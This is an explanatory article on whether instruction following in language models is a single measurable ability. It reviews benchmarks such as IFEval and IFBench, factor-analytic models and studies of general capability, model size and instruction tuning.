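# Is instruction following a single measurable capability?

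## What the question asks and how test scores could answer it

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) to do what a written request tells it to. Developers train models for it directly, and most publish a score for it when they release a new model. Readers tend to treat that score as a measurement of a single attribute that models have to different degrees. Psychologists use the word "construct" for an unobserved attribute that a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the test score.

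Scores on instruction-following tests might mostly reflect general capability, so that stronger models do better on them for the same reason they do better at mathematics. The scores might also reflect a distinct ability to follow instructions, beyond general capability. Or "instruction following" might be one name for several largely unrelated skills. Each view implies something about how scores should correlate, so data can count for or against it.

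Researchers define instruction following in different ways. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, a paper from the company AI21 Labs, define it as satisfying explicit constraints on a response while still performing the underlying task. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, give a formal version. An instruction contains a set of constraints, a checking function returns 1 or 0 for each depending on whether the response meets it, and the model should produce the most probable response for which every check returns 1. Both definitions are based on what the request states. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, tie instruction following to how well models align with human intents, which is much broader because people intend more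 than they write down.

### One request that needs three skills

An example from *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap between the narrow and the wide reading. A user has to pick up their son and wants a short, polite text message, in 20 words, asking a supervisor for leave. Yang, Guo and colleagues split this request into one background fact (the son) and five sub-instructions.

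If the user in the example had also mentioned earlier in the conversation that the supervisor's name is Dana, that the school closes at three today and that the drive takes half an hour, a good reply would be: "Hi Dana, may I please leave at 2:30 today to pick up my son? School closes at three. Thank you."

Keeping that message to exactly 20 words is a matter of format compliance, which means meeting stated requirements on the form of the output, such as length, layout or required words. The message also says when the leave starts. The user didn't ask for this, but a supervisor would need to know it before agreeing. Including it takes goal inference, which means working out what a person wants when the request does not fully say it. The name and the departure time both depend on things the user said earlier. Drawing on them is context use, which means applying relevant information and earlier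 instructions from the conversation, documents or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

A model can manage one of these without the others. "Dear Supervisor, I would like to politely request leave. I must pick up my son. Thank you very much indeed" is also polite and 20 words long. It would pass any automatic length check, but Dana would have to write back to ask when. Most people would rather send a 30-word message with the right name and time, but it would fail the same check.

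The three skills overlap somewhat. Politeness, for instance, is a stated requirement, but deciding how polite to be with this particular supervisor takes some inference. Still, the skills differ enough that a model could in principle be good at one and poor at another, and the question is whether real models are like that.

### What five benchmarks ask, and how they score it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Five benchmarks appear often in work on instruction following, and their differences affect what we could conclude if their results agreed.

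IFEval is the most widely used test of instruction following. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* and designed it to be scored without human graders or a second model as judge. They used only verifiable constraints, which are instructions that a program can check, because an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. The 25 types of constraint include a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, no commas, and an answer entirely in lowercase. To make the 541 prompts, they added one to three constraints to a base request, used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

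Each model gets four accuracy figures, strict and loose at both the prompt level and the instruction level. At the prompt level, a response passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, while at the instruction level each constraint counts separately. Strict accuracy is based on the response as written. Loose accuracy is based on eight versions of the response, with the first line, the last line, or the bold and italic marks removed in various combinations, and gives a pass if any version passes. This is done because an opening like "Sure, here it is:" could otherwise make a response fail. The choice of level affects the score. In November 2023, the same GPT-4 responses had a strict accuracy of 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level.

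One of the prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a response that named the wrong builder within that limit would pass.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench on the same plan but with constraints new to the models, because many models had overfitted to IFEval's small set. It has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types in seven categories: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying, and a custom group. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The constraints can be awkward, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question. Programs again measure strict and loose accuracy. In one setting, the request and the constraint arrive together. In another, the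 model sees a request, an answer to it, and a follow-up message asking for a rewrite that meets the constraint.

Pyatkin and colleagues also illustrate the limits of this kind of scoring with a user who wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice. The constraint makes it harder to write a usable recipe, but a response earns points only for obeying the constraint. Goldstein and colleagues point out that neither IFEval nor IFBench scores the main task.

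*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a plain request (recommend five films) and adds up to five constraints, one at a time (the films must be Chinese, then they must also have been released before 1990). Its 820 instructions cover five categories (content, situation, style, format and example) and a mixed group. Programs grade the closed-ended items, and GPT-4, which is shown the whole chain of instructions, grades the open-ended ones. On 100 cases, GPT-4's grades matched the majority vote of three human experts 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 67% when the researchers instead used a standard prompt for rating overall quality and counted a score above 5 out of 10 as success. This is some evidence that meeting the constraints is different from writing a good answer, even to a grader.

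Each model gets three scores. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet all their constraints, the soft satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints met, and the third score is the number of consecutive levels the model passes, starting from level one. At level five, GPT-4 had a hard rate of 61.9% and a soft rate of 72.3%. Some drop in the hard rate is expected as constraints are added, even if a model meets each one just as often. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently, would meet all five only 59% of the time.

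*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) replaces one overall judgement with many small ones by breaking 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. For an instruction to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, the questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. The score, called the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the share of questions answered "yes". The easy set has 2.7 questions per instruction and the hard set 6.3, and GPT-4 grades the full benchmark. About two thirds of the constraints in the easy set concern content, and one question is whether a questionnaire would be helpful to hotel guests. That comes close to goal inference. Qin and colleagues count it as a weakness of the easy set because graders struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

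ComplexBench, the last of the five, tests instructions that combine constraints in different ways. Wen and colleagues wrote 1,150 instructions with 5,306 yes-or-no scoring questions. The constraints can apply all at once ("and"), in sequence ("chain"), or by condition ("selection"), and any of these can be nested inside any other. One instruction asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the work contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. If a model takes the wrong branch, every question about the right branch counts as a "no". Where a rule can settle a question, a model extracts the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. GPT-4 answers the remaining questions. In a sample of 200 instructions, a rule could settle only 17% of the questions. On those, the combined method agreed with human graders 95% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4 alone.

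Compared with the text message to Dana, the five benchmarks cover the three skills very unevenly. All of them test format compliance, and IFEval and IFBench test almost nothing else. FollowBench comes closest to testing context use in its situation category, where the added "constraint" may be a fact about the user, such as having a small child at home, that should shape the advice. The same category contains math word problems and code generation, so its score is hard to interpret as a measure of context use alone. The five benchmarks barely test goal inference, apart from a few questions about helpfulness. *StructFlowBench* (2025), which introduces a later benchmark for longer conversations, describes earlier benchmarks as mostly single-turn and says that even those that split one instruction into several turns miss the goals users bring to a conversation.

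So even close agreement among these five could show at most that tests of stated constraints measure the same thing. Finding out whether that thing extends to unstated wishes requires different tests.

### What one ability would do to the scores

Suppose a hundred models take several tests. For each pair of tests, we can calculate the correlation between the models' scores. The correlation is 1 if scores on one test rise in a perfect straight line with scores on the other, and 0 if the scores have no linear relation. If a single ability lay behind all the tests, the correlations would follow a particular pattern.

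The simplest version is the one-factor model, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and his work on school marks at the start of the twentieth century. For every test,

score = loading × ability + error.

The ability is a latent factor, a variable that researchers infer from the correlations between scores and use to explain those correlations. A test's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. The error is everything else that affects the score, including chance in which prompts were chosen and anything specific to that test. We scale the scores and the ability to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we assume that the errors are unrelated to the ability and to one another.

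The prediction follows in one step. With scores on that scale, the correlation of two tests is the average, over all models, of the product of their scores. Multiply out (loading₁ × ability + error₁) by (loading₂ × ability + error₂). Every term with an error in it averages to zero, and the average of ability squared is 1. What remains is loading₁ × loading₂. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at

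- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,
- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63,
- 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that comes from the ability. The weakest of these tests fits the model even though about half of its variation (51%) comes from something else. Correlations don't have to be near 1 for a single ability to explain them, but each must equal the product of the two tests' loadings.

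Three tests are too few to check the one-factor model, because there are three correlations and three loadings, and one can nearly always find loadings that reproduce the correlations exactly. A fourth test makes the check possible. If its loading is 0.6, its correlations with the other three should be 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and under the model the product of the two pairs' correlations is the same each time. Pairing test 1 with 2 and test 3 with 4 gives 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.302, and the other two pairings, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, also give 0.302. If tests 1 and 2 also shared something else, such as the same word-counting code, their correlation might be 0.80. The first product would then rise to 0.336, and the one-factor model would fail.

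If format compliance and context use were separate skills, a correlated-factors model would fit better. In this model, each test loads on one factor, and the factors may correlate. Two tests of the same skill correlate at the product of their loadings, as before. For tests of different skills, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and a factor correlation of 0.5, two tests would correlate at 0.72 if they measure the same skill and 0.36 if they measure different skills. The correlation matrix would therefore show blocks, with higher correlations within each kind of test than between kinds. As the correlation between the factors approaches 1, the blocks fade and the model reduces to the one-factor model.

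A bifactor model splits things differently. Each test item reflects a general factor and also one narrower factor that is independent of it:

score = general loading × general factor + specific loading × specific factor + error.

A general factor is one on which nearly all tests load, whatever their subject. A specific factor is what a group of items still has in common after the general factor is accounted for. If every item has a general loading of 0.7 and a specific loading of 0.5, two items from the same group correlate at 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74, and two items from different groups correlate at 0.7² = 0.49. These blocks of correlations look much like those of the correlated-factors model, but the interpretation differs. If the general factor is general capability, a distinct ability to follow instructions would have to appear as a specific factor.

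In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted these models to real scores. They compared six structures using item-by-item results from more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face. The data covered six benchmarks, including IFEval. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, the one-factor model scored 0.06, and the correlated-factors and bifactor models both scored 0.05. Hardy and colleagues continued with the bifactor model, partly because it predicted answers left out of the fitting much better than the correlated-factors model did.

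The narrow gap in fit is one reason for care with any claim that the data show one factor or several. Another is that when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted the models, the flexible ones could still fit well, although the groups no longer meant anything. They also note that the bifactor model has a known tendency to find too large a general factor with human test-takers, and that nobody has studied whether it does so with language models. IFEval was the only instruction-following test in their data, so they cannot tell whether a factor specific to it is an ability to follow instructions or something peculiar to the test.

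### Agreement that comes from model size

Large models do better than small ones at nearly everything. If a comparison includes a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and one with 400 billion, almost any two tests will rank the larger model higher, even if they measure unrelated skills. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor in their data correlates closely with the number of parameters. A high correlation between two instruction tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from size.

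The usual remedy is a partial correlation, the correlation left between two scores after a third variable is held fixed. Write r₁₂ for the correlation of the two tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ for the correlation of each test with size. Then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²)].

The numerator subtracts the correlation that size alone would produce. The denominator rescales the remainder by the variation that size doesn't explain. If two tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and each correlates at 0.9 with size, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The numerator is then 0.04, the denominator is 0.19, and the partial correlation is about 0.21. Among models of equal size, a model's score on one test would only weakly predict its score on the other, despite the strong overall correlation.

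That result is fragile. If the correlation between the tests had been 0.88, the partial correlation would have been 0.37, and at 0.82 it would have been 0.05. A correlation estimated from a few dozen models, let alone nine or ten, could easily be off by 0.03. The models are also not independent. Many entries on public leaderboards are lightly retrained or merged copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues stress, so a count in the thousands exaggerates the evidence.

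Size is also only a stand-in for general capability. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly because one had better data or longer training, and for many commercial models the number is not public. Suppose general capability is the only ability behind two tests, with loadings of 0.95, and that it correlates at 0.8 with size. The tests then correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.76 with size, and their partial correlation with size held fixed is 0.77. That looks like evidence of a distinct shared ability, even though the example assumes there is none. A low partial correlation is thus fairly good evidence against a distinct ability, but a high one needs to be checked with a better measure of general capability, such as scores on mathematics and knowledge tests. However, if following instructions is part of what it takes to score well in mathematics, holding the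 mathematics score fixed removes some of the ability being studied.

### Agreeing with the right tests

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to measure personality and intelligence. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955) that when there is no direct standard to compare a test with, researchers have to interpret its scores through a network of expected relations: what the construct should correlate with, what it should not correlate with, and what should change it. The interpretation is justified when those expectations hold up.

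Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of that into a procedure in 1959. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). The second requirement is easier to forget. If a new test of instruction following correlated at 0.9 with IFEval but also at 0.9 with a vocabulary test, it would show convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

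Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests can agree because they share a way of measuring. They therefore proposed measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations in one table. The most important correlations are those between tests of the same construct by different methods. These should be higher than the correlations between tests of different constructs, including pairs that share a method.

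The five benchmarks fit this scheme only in part. IFEval and IFBench use almost the same method, in which programs check surface features under the same strict and loose rules, so their scores could agree because both reward skills such as counting words. InfoBench and ComplexBench both rely on GPT-4 as a judge, so its biases could affect both scores. Comparing IFEval with InfoBench is more informative, because the two share little apart from the construct. On discriminant validity, ComplexBench scores correlated at 0.81 with IFEval and 0.90 with MATH, a test of competition mathematics, across the nine models that Wen and colleagues compared. If instruction following were a distinct ability, the correlation with IFEval should be the higher of the two, though nine models are too few to establish much.

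### A cause of the scores or a sum of them

In all of the models above, the ability produces the scores, so if it rises, scores should rise on every test that loads on it. A single number can also come from adding scores up, as a cost-of-living index combines rent, food and fuel. The index is useful even though nobody thinks a hidden "cost of living" drives the price of bread.

The arithmetic can look the same whether a total score reflects an ability or is an index. Hardy and colleagues show the difference by the direction of the arrows in their diagrams, which run from a latent factor to the item scores it causes, or from the item scores to the total they make up. If an ability causes the scores, they must correlate, and one could drop a test or swap it for another with a similar loading without changing what the total means. The parts of an index may be unrelated, and dropping one changes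 what the index is about, as dropping rent from a cost-of-living index would.

A combined score can also hide differences between skills. A model that meets 90% of format constraints and picks up on 50% of unstated goals has an average of 70%, and so does a model with the reverse profile. If a single ability lay behind both scores, gaps that wide would be rare, and the average would describe most models well. If the skills are separate, the average is still legitimate, but it depends on weights that someone chose. InfoBench, for example, counts every yes-or-no question equally, so an instruction with six questions has twice the influence of one with three.

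A benchmark can produce a total score whether its tasks measure one ability or several, so the existence of an "instruction-following score" is not evidence that instruction following is one ability.

### What each view predicts

The three views imply different results for correlations, training experiments and studies of what happens inside a model.

| View | Correlations | Training on one kind of instruction | Mechanism inside the model |
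|---|---|---|---|
| Scores mostly reflect general capability | Instruction tests agree with mathematics and knowledge tests about as well as with each other, and little agreement is left after allowing for general capability | Other kinds improve only as far as the model gets better at tasks in general | The same components serve instructions and other tasks, with nothing special to instructions |
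| One distinct ability | Instruction tests of every kind still agree after allowing for general capability, and agree less with other tests | Other kinds improve too, including goal inference and context use, without a matching gain in mathematics | One shared component or pattern of activity; altering it changes how well the model follows instructions of every kind |
| Several skills under one name | Tests form blocks by kind, with weak or even negative agreement between blocks after allowing for general capability | Gains stay close to the trained kind, and other kinds may get worse | Different components for different kinds; altering one leaves the rest mostly as they were |

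High raw correlations between tests do not show whether instruction following reflects general capability, one distinct ability, or several strongly related skills, because all three would produce them. The useful evidence is in the correlations that remain after controlling for general capability, and in comparisons between very different tests, such as keeping to a word limit and inferring an unstated wish. Results could also be mixed, with scores fitting a bifactor model that has a large general factor and a small one specific to instructions. This would partly support both the general capability view and the distinct ability view, and the remaining question would be whether the specific factor is large enough to matter.

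Correlations can also reflect what developers choose to train, and statistical controls can't fully remove this effect. A company that pays for good data on formatting probably also pays for good data on long conversations, so its models will do well at both even if the two skills are entirely separate. In the leaderboard data, who had submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. Training experiments avoid this problem because the researcher changes one thing in one model and observes what else changes. But their results can be ambiguous, since a gain that spreads from one set of word-count constraints to another may only reflect better counting. Studies of mechanism can help by testing whether the same components are at work in both cases, although a component that only detects the presence of an instruction could serve several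 separate skills.

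## The view that the scores mostly reflect general capability

Following instructions takes many of the same skills as other language tasks. For example, one IFBench constraint requires a response to contain two declarative sentences for every question. To meet it, a model has to understand the request, tell the two kinds of sentence apart, plan ahead and keep count. A stronger model should be better at each of these steps, and may need no other ability to do well on the test.

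Scores on tests of other abilities also depend partly on instruction following, because most benchmarks tell the model how to answer. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, had ten models play a game in which they search numbered boxes for hidden tokens. In the hard text version, the open model GLM-4.5V averaged 43 replies per run with no readable move, though the number varied widely across its three runs. GPT-5 had no such replies. The game is meant to test working memory, but a model also loses turns when it doesn't state its move properly.

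### IFBench among nine other tests

The most direct evidence for this view comes from the same paper, in which Haznitrama and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including IFBench. A single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. IFBench had a loading of 0.861 on this factor, close to the 0.870 of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and above the 0.825 of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading, at 0.943.

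Based on the squared loadings, the factor accounts for about 74% of the variation in IFBench scores and 68% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores. A model's score on the factor therefore predicts how well it follows unusual constraints slightly better than it predicts how well it does on a knowledge exam.

The ten benchmarks also included AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, a skill close to context use. Its loading was 0.875. If the one-factor model is right, IFBench should correlate with AA-LCR at 0.861 × 0.875 = 0.75, and with the science questions at 0.861 × 0.943 = 0.81. If a distinct ability covered both constraints and context, we would expect IFBench to correlate more strongly with AA-LCR than with the science questions. However, the fitted model implies these correlations, and the observed ones may differ.

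About 26% of the variation in IFBench scores does not come from the general factor. Some of it could reflect a distinct ability to follow instructions, mixed with chance and quirks of the test. This analysis is limited by having only one instruction-following test, IFBench, among the ten, just as Hardy and colleagues were limited by having only IFEval.

### Epoch AI's wider comparison

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks of many kinds using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models' scores on each test. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common, and the median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (Its description of the method counts 15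 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) If the categories measured separate skills, the gap between those two medians would normally be wider.

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The data came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest lay between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is much like an average of all the benchmarks.

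The first component captures half of the variance, which is less than the correlations might suggest. If 17 tests all correlated at 0.73, it would capture about 75%. The two analyses cover different benchmarks and models, and the size of a general factor depends a good deal on which are chosen. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores in the component analysis from the five most similar models, which may make the data look more consistent than they are.

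Neither analysis provides much direct evidence about instruction following. Epoch AI names 18 benchmarks for its first two components, covering science, mathematics, coding, games, computer use and video, but none is a dedicated instruction-following test. The closest is LiveBench, a composite that has included instruction-following tasks, but it enters the analysis as a single score. The correlation analysis has no category for instruction following. Epoch AI's results therefore show that benchmarks in general have a lot in common, but instruction tests could still be an exception, though the IFBench loading is the reason to doubt that they are a large exception.

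### Earlier evidence for a general factor

Psychologists looked for a general factor in language models before most of these benchmarks existed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their sample was only 29 language models, and their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

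Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Every correlation among their 12 tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. Among people, different tests of cognitive ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. It would account for 94% of the variance in a total score over all the tests (a statistic called omega hierarchical). A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the factor, at 0.96. These results support using a single overall score for models, at least on tests like these.

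Ilić and Gignac found that a one-factor model fitted the scores badly. They had predicted four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model gave no sensible solution. They settled on a model with a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

Their battery was also narrow, which they acknowledge may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, and 11 are multiple choice, so Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies. None of the 12 measures instruction following, and a multiple-choice exam can test little of it.

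### Is the general factor just model size?

The main objection is that the general factor may be an effect of model size rather than an ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, that the factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for the number of parameters.

An ordinary factor model has no place for size. It has only scores, capabilities and errors, so if size affects every score, the model has to treat that effect as a capability. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" adds a second step:

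- capability = weight × log(size) + remainder,
- score = loading × capability + error.

Because size enters as a logarithm, going from one billion parameters to two billion counts as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion. Size has a separate weight for each capability, so it can help some more than others. The remainder allows two models of equal size to differ in capability. This treats size as a cause of capabilities, so no capability has to stand in for it.

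Scores start near the level of guessing, climb as size increases, and flatten out towards 100%. Kearns therefore also transformed the scores to straighten this curve before fitting. He compared four versions of the model, with and without size and with and without the transformation.

Kearns used results from 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems chosen because they were difficult for earlier models. With neither change, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. He takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory.

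His own results make that conclusion doubtful. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same split as when he included it. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The factors in his model can also correlate with one another, and all three large ones rise with size, so a general factor could still be present in those correlations.

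A simpler check in the thesis supports the same conclusion. Kearns predicted each subtask score from model size alone, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so about three quarters of the agreement remained. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated with parameter count at only 0.54, which is too low for the two to be the same. Differences in training data, which parameter count doesn't capture, could still account for some of the remaining agreement.

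Kearns also tested whether his model could predict scores on a subtask left out of the fitting. It had smaller errors than a method based on principal components for 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

BIG-Bench Hard is not a test of instruction following. Its subtasks include detecting sarcasm, logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects. The leaderboard presents them as multiple-choice questions and takes whichever answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. Even a model that would have ignored the requested format gets a valid answer this way, so the scores don't measure format compliance. The same leaderboard had IFEval results, but Kearns did not use them. His argument is a good reason to check for the effect of model size in any study of instruction following, but it doesn't show what such a check would find.

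A wide range of release dates can create the same illusion as a wide range of sizes. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to reduce this problem by analysing models from different periods separately. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. If that drop is real, models are becoming more specialised, and older evidence overstates the general factor. But the two groups had eight and four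 models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change in structure. Scores on some of the tests were also close to the maximum by then, and when all models score near 100%, the differences between them are mostly noise.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Even if the general factor is real and reflects more than model size, it could have different causes. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, and every score rises with it. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

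In the deep world, an IFBench score is nearly redundant, because one could predict most of it from mathematics and science scores. In the contingent world, that prediction works only while developers keep investing in instruction following as well as mathematics and science. "General capability" would then be a name for how much developers invest. A company that stopped collecting instruction data could keep improving at mathematics while its instruction-following scores stayed flat.

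Correlations cannot separate the two worlds, because both lead to Spearman's one-factor equation. In the contingent world, suppose that each developer has a certain level of investment and spreads it over all the separate skills. Investment then takes the place of ability:

score = loading × investment + error.

The correlations are the same whether the common cause is one ability inside the model or one budget outside it, so both cases pass the four-test check for a single factor. Adding more models or tests only makes the estimate of this pattern more precise.

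There is a third possibility, which goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916 and which Krakauer brings into the debate about AI. Each test may draw on many small, independent processes, and two tests correlate because some of their processes are the same. If all processes count equally, then

correlation = number shared / √(number in test 1 × number in test 2).

If there are 100 processes and each test uses 80 of them picked at random, two tests share 64 on average and correlate at 0.80 (64/80). A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor even though no single ability exists. This is quite plausible for instruction following, because keeping to a word limit and solving a word problem both require a model to parse a request and keep track of numbers, even if they have little else in common. Krakauer also mentions mutualism, the theory that separate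 abilities correlate because they help one another develop.

Epoch AI sees its second principal component as weak evidence that a model's abilities depend partly on what its developer concentrates on. Models with high scores on this component did well at agentic tasks (operating a computer over many steps) but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. However, the component was barely larger than one would expect from random data.

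One argument against this view is that developers spend money on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. If one general ability determined all the scores, much of that spending would be unnecessary. But the specialised data might also produce broad improvements.

Epoch AI suggests that one could find out by taking a test of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether its scores still follow general capability. The deep explanation predicts that they would. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, though, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

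IFBench was close to such a test when it came out, because Pyatkin and colleagues wrote its constraints to be unfamiliar to models. The deep explanation predicts its high loading. However, some of the 156 models may have been released after IFBench and trained on similar constraints, in which case the contingent explanation also predicts a high loading. Training experiments avoid this uncertainty.

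## The view that there is one distinct ability to follow instructions

The most intuitive reason to think that following instructions is a distinct ability is the effect of instruction tuning, a short period of training on example requests and answers. Before this training, a pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and it often responds to a question by writing more questions. Afterward, the same model answers the question and does what people ask, even though the training adds little knowledge.

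If there is one distinct ability to follow instructions, some variation in instruction-following scores should remain after removing general capability, and that variation should depend more on a model's training than on its size. In Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, the general factor left about 26% of the variation in IFBench scores unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits a one-factor model to the Open LLM Leaderboard and reports a loading of 0.587 for IFEval, though the loading for MATH is even lower, at 0.513. The IFEval loading leaves 66% of the variation in IFEval scores unexplained. Chance and quirks of the test account for some of that 66%, but it is unclear whether a distinct ability accounts for the rest.

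### What remains of IFEval after the general factor

In the bifactor model that Hardy and colleagues fitted, the IFEval factor is whatever IFEval's items have in common beyond general capability. Hardy and colleagues then asked what predicts a model's position on each factor:

position = slope × log₁₀(parameters) + effects of training labels + contributor effect + remainder.

The training labels come from the leaderboard, for instance "pretrained only". The contributor effect absorbs what models from the same source have in common, which helps with the problem of near-copies. For each slope or label effect, Hardy and colleagues also report a reliability, which is near 1 if the estimate hardly changes across repeated fits:

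reliability = effect² / (effect² + variance of the effect).

The table gives some of their estimates, with the reliability in brackets.

| | General factor | IFEval factor | MATH factor | GPQA factor | MuSR factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.04 (0.07) |
| "Chat template" / instruction tuning | −0.22 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) | 0.29 (0.86) | −0.66 (0.44) | −1.03 (0.47) |
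| Chat (RLHF, DPO) | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | −0.92 (0.79) | 0.42 (0.37) | 0.52 (0.36) |
| Domain-specific tuning | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.80 (0.95) | −0.43 (0.86) | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.39 (0.45) |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | −0.61 (0.87) | 0.14 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.80) |

Larger models score much higher on the general factor but not on the IFEval factor. The slope for the IFEval factor is −0.08, with a reliability of 0.39, which implies that it typically varies by about 0.10 from fit to fit. The slope is small in any case and could easily be zero.

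The chat-template label has by far the largest effect on the IFEval factor, at 1.82, varying by only about 0.2. A chat template is a fixed layout of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. Models usually have one because someone trained them on conversations, and Hardy and colleagues pair the label with instruction tuning. The label is also associated with slightly lower scores on the general factor, and with lower though less stable scores on the factors for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries).

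Instruction tuning is associated with higher IFEval scores, general capability doesn't account for the difference, and extra parameters don't make up for a lack of tuning. This pattern is close to what one would expect if instruction following were a distinct ability.

The chat label complicates this reading. It marks models trained with RLHF or DPO, which use people's preferences between answers and so should make a model better at doing what people want. Yet the label has an effect of −0.84 on the IFEval factor, almost the same as "pretrained only". A model can carry both the chat and chat-template labels, and if their effects add, the combined effect is still positive, at 1.82 − 0.84 = 0.98. But among models of the same size and with the same chat-template status, those with preference training do no better on the IFEval factor than those with no training beyond pretraining.

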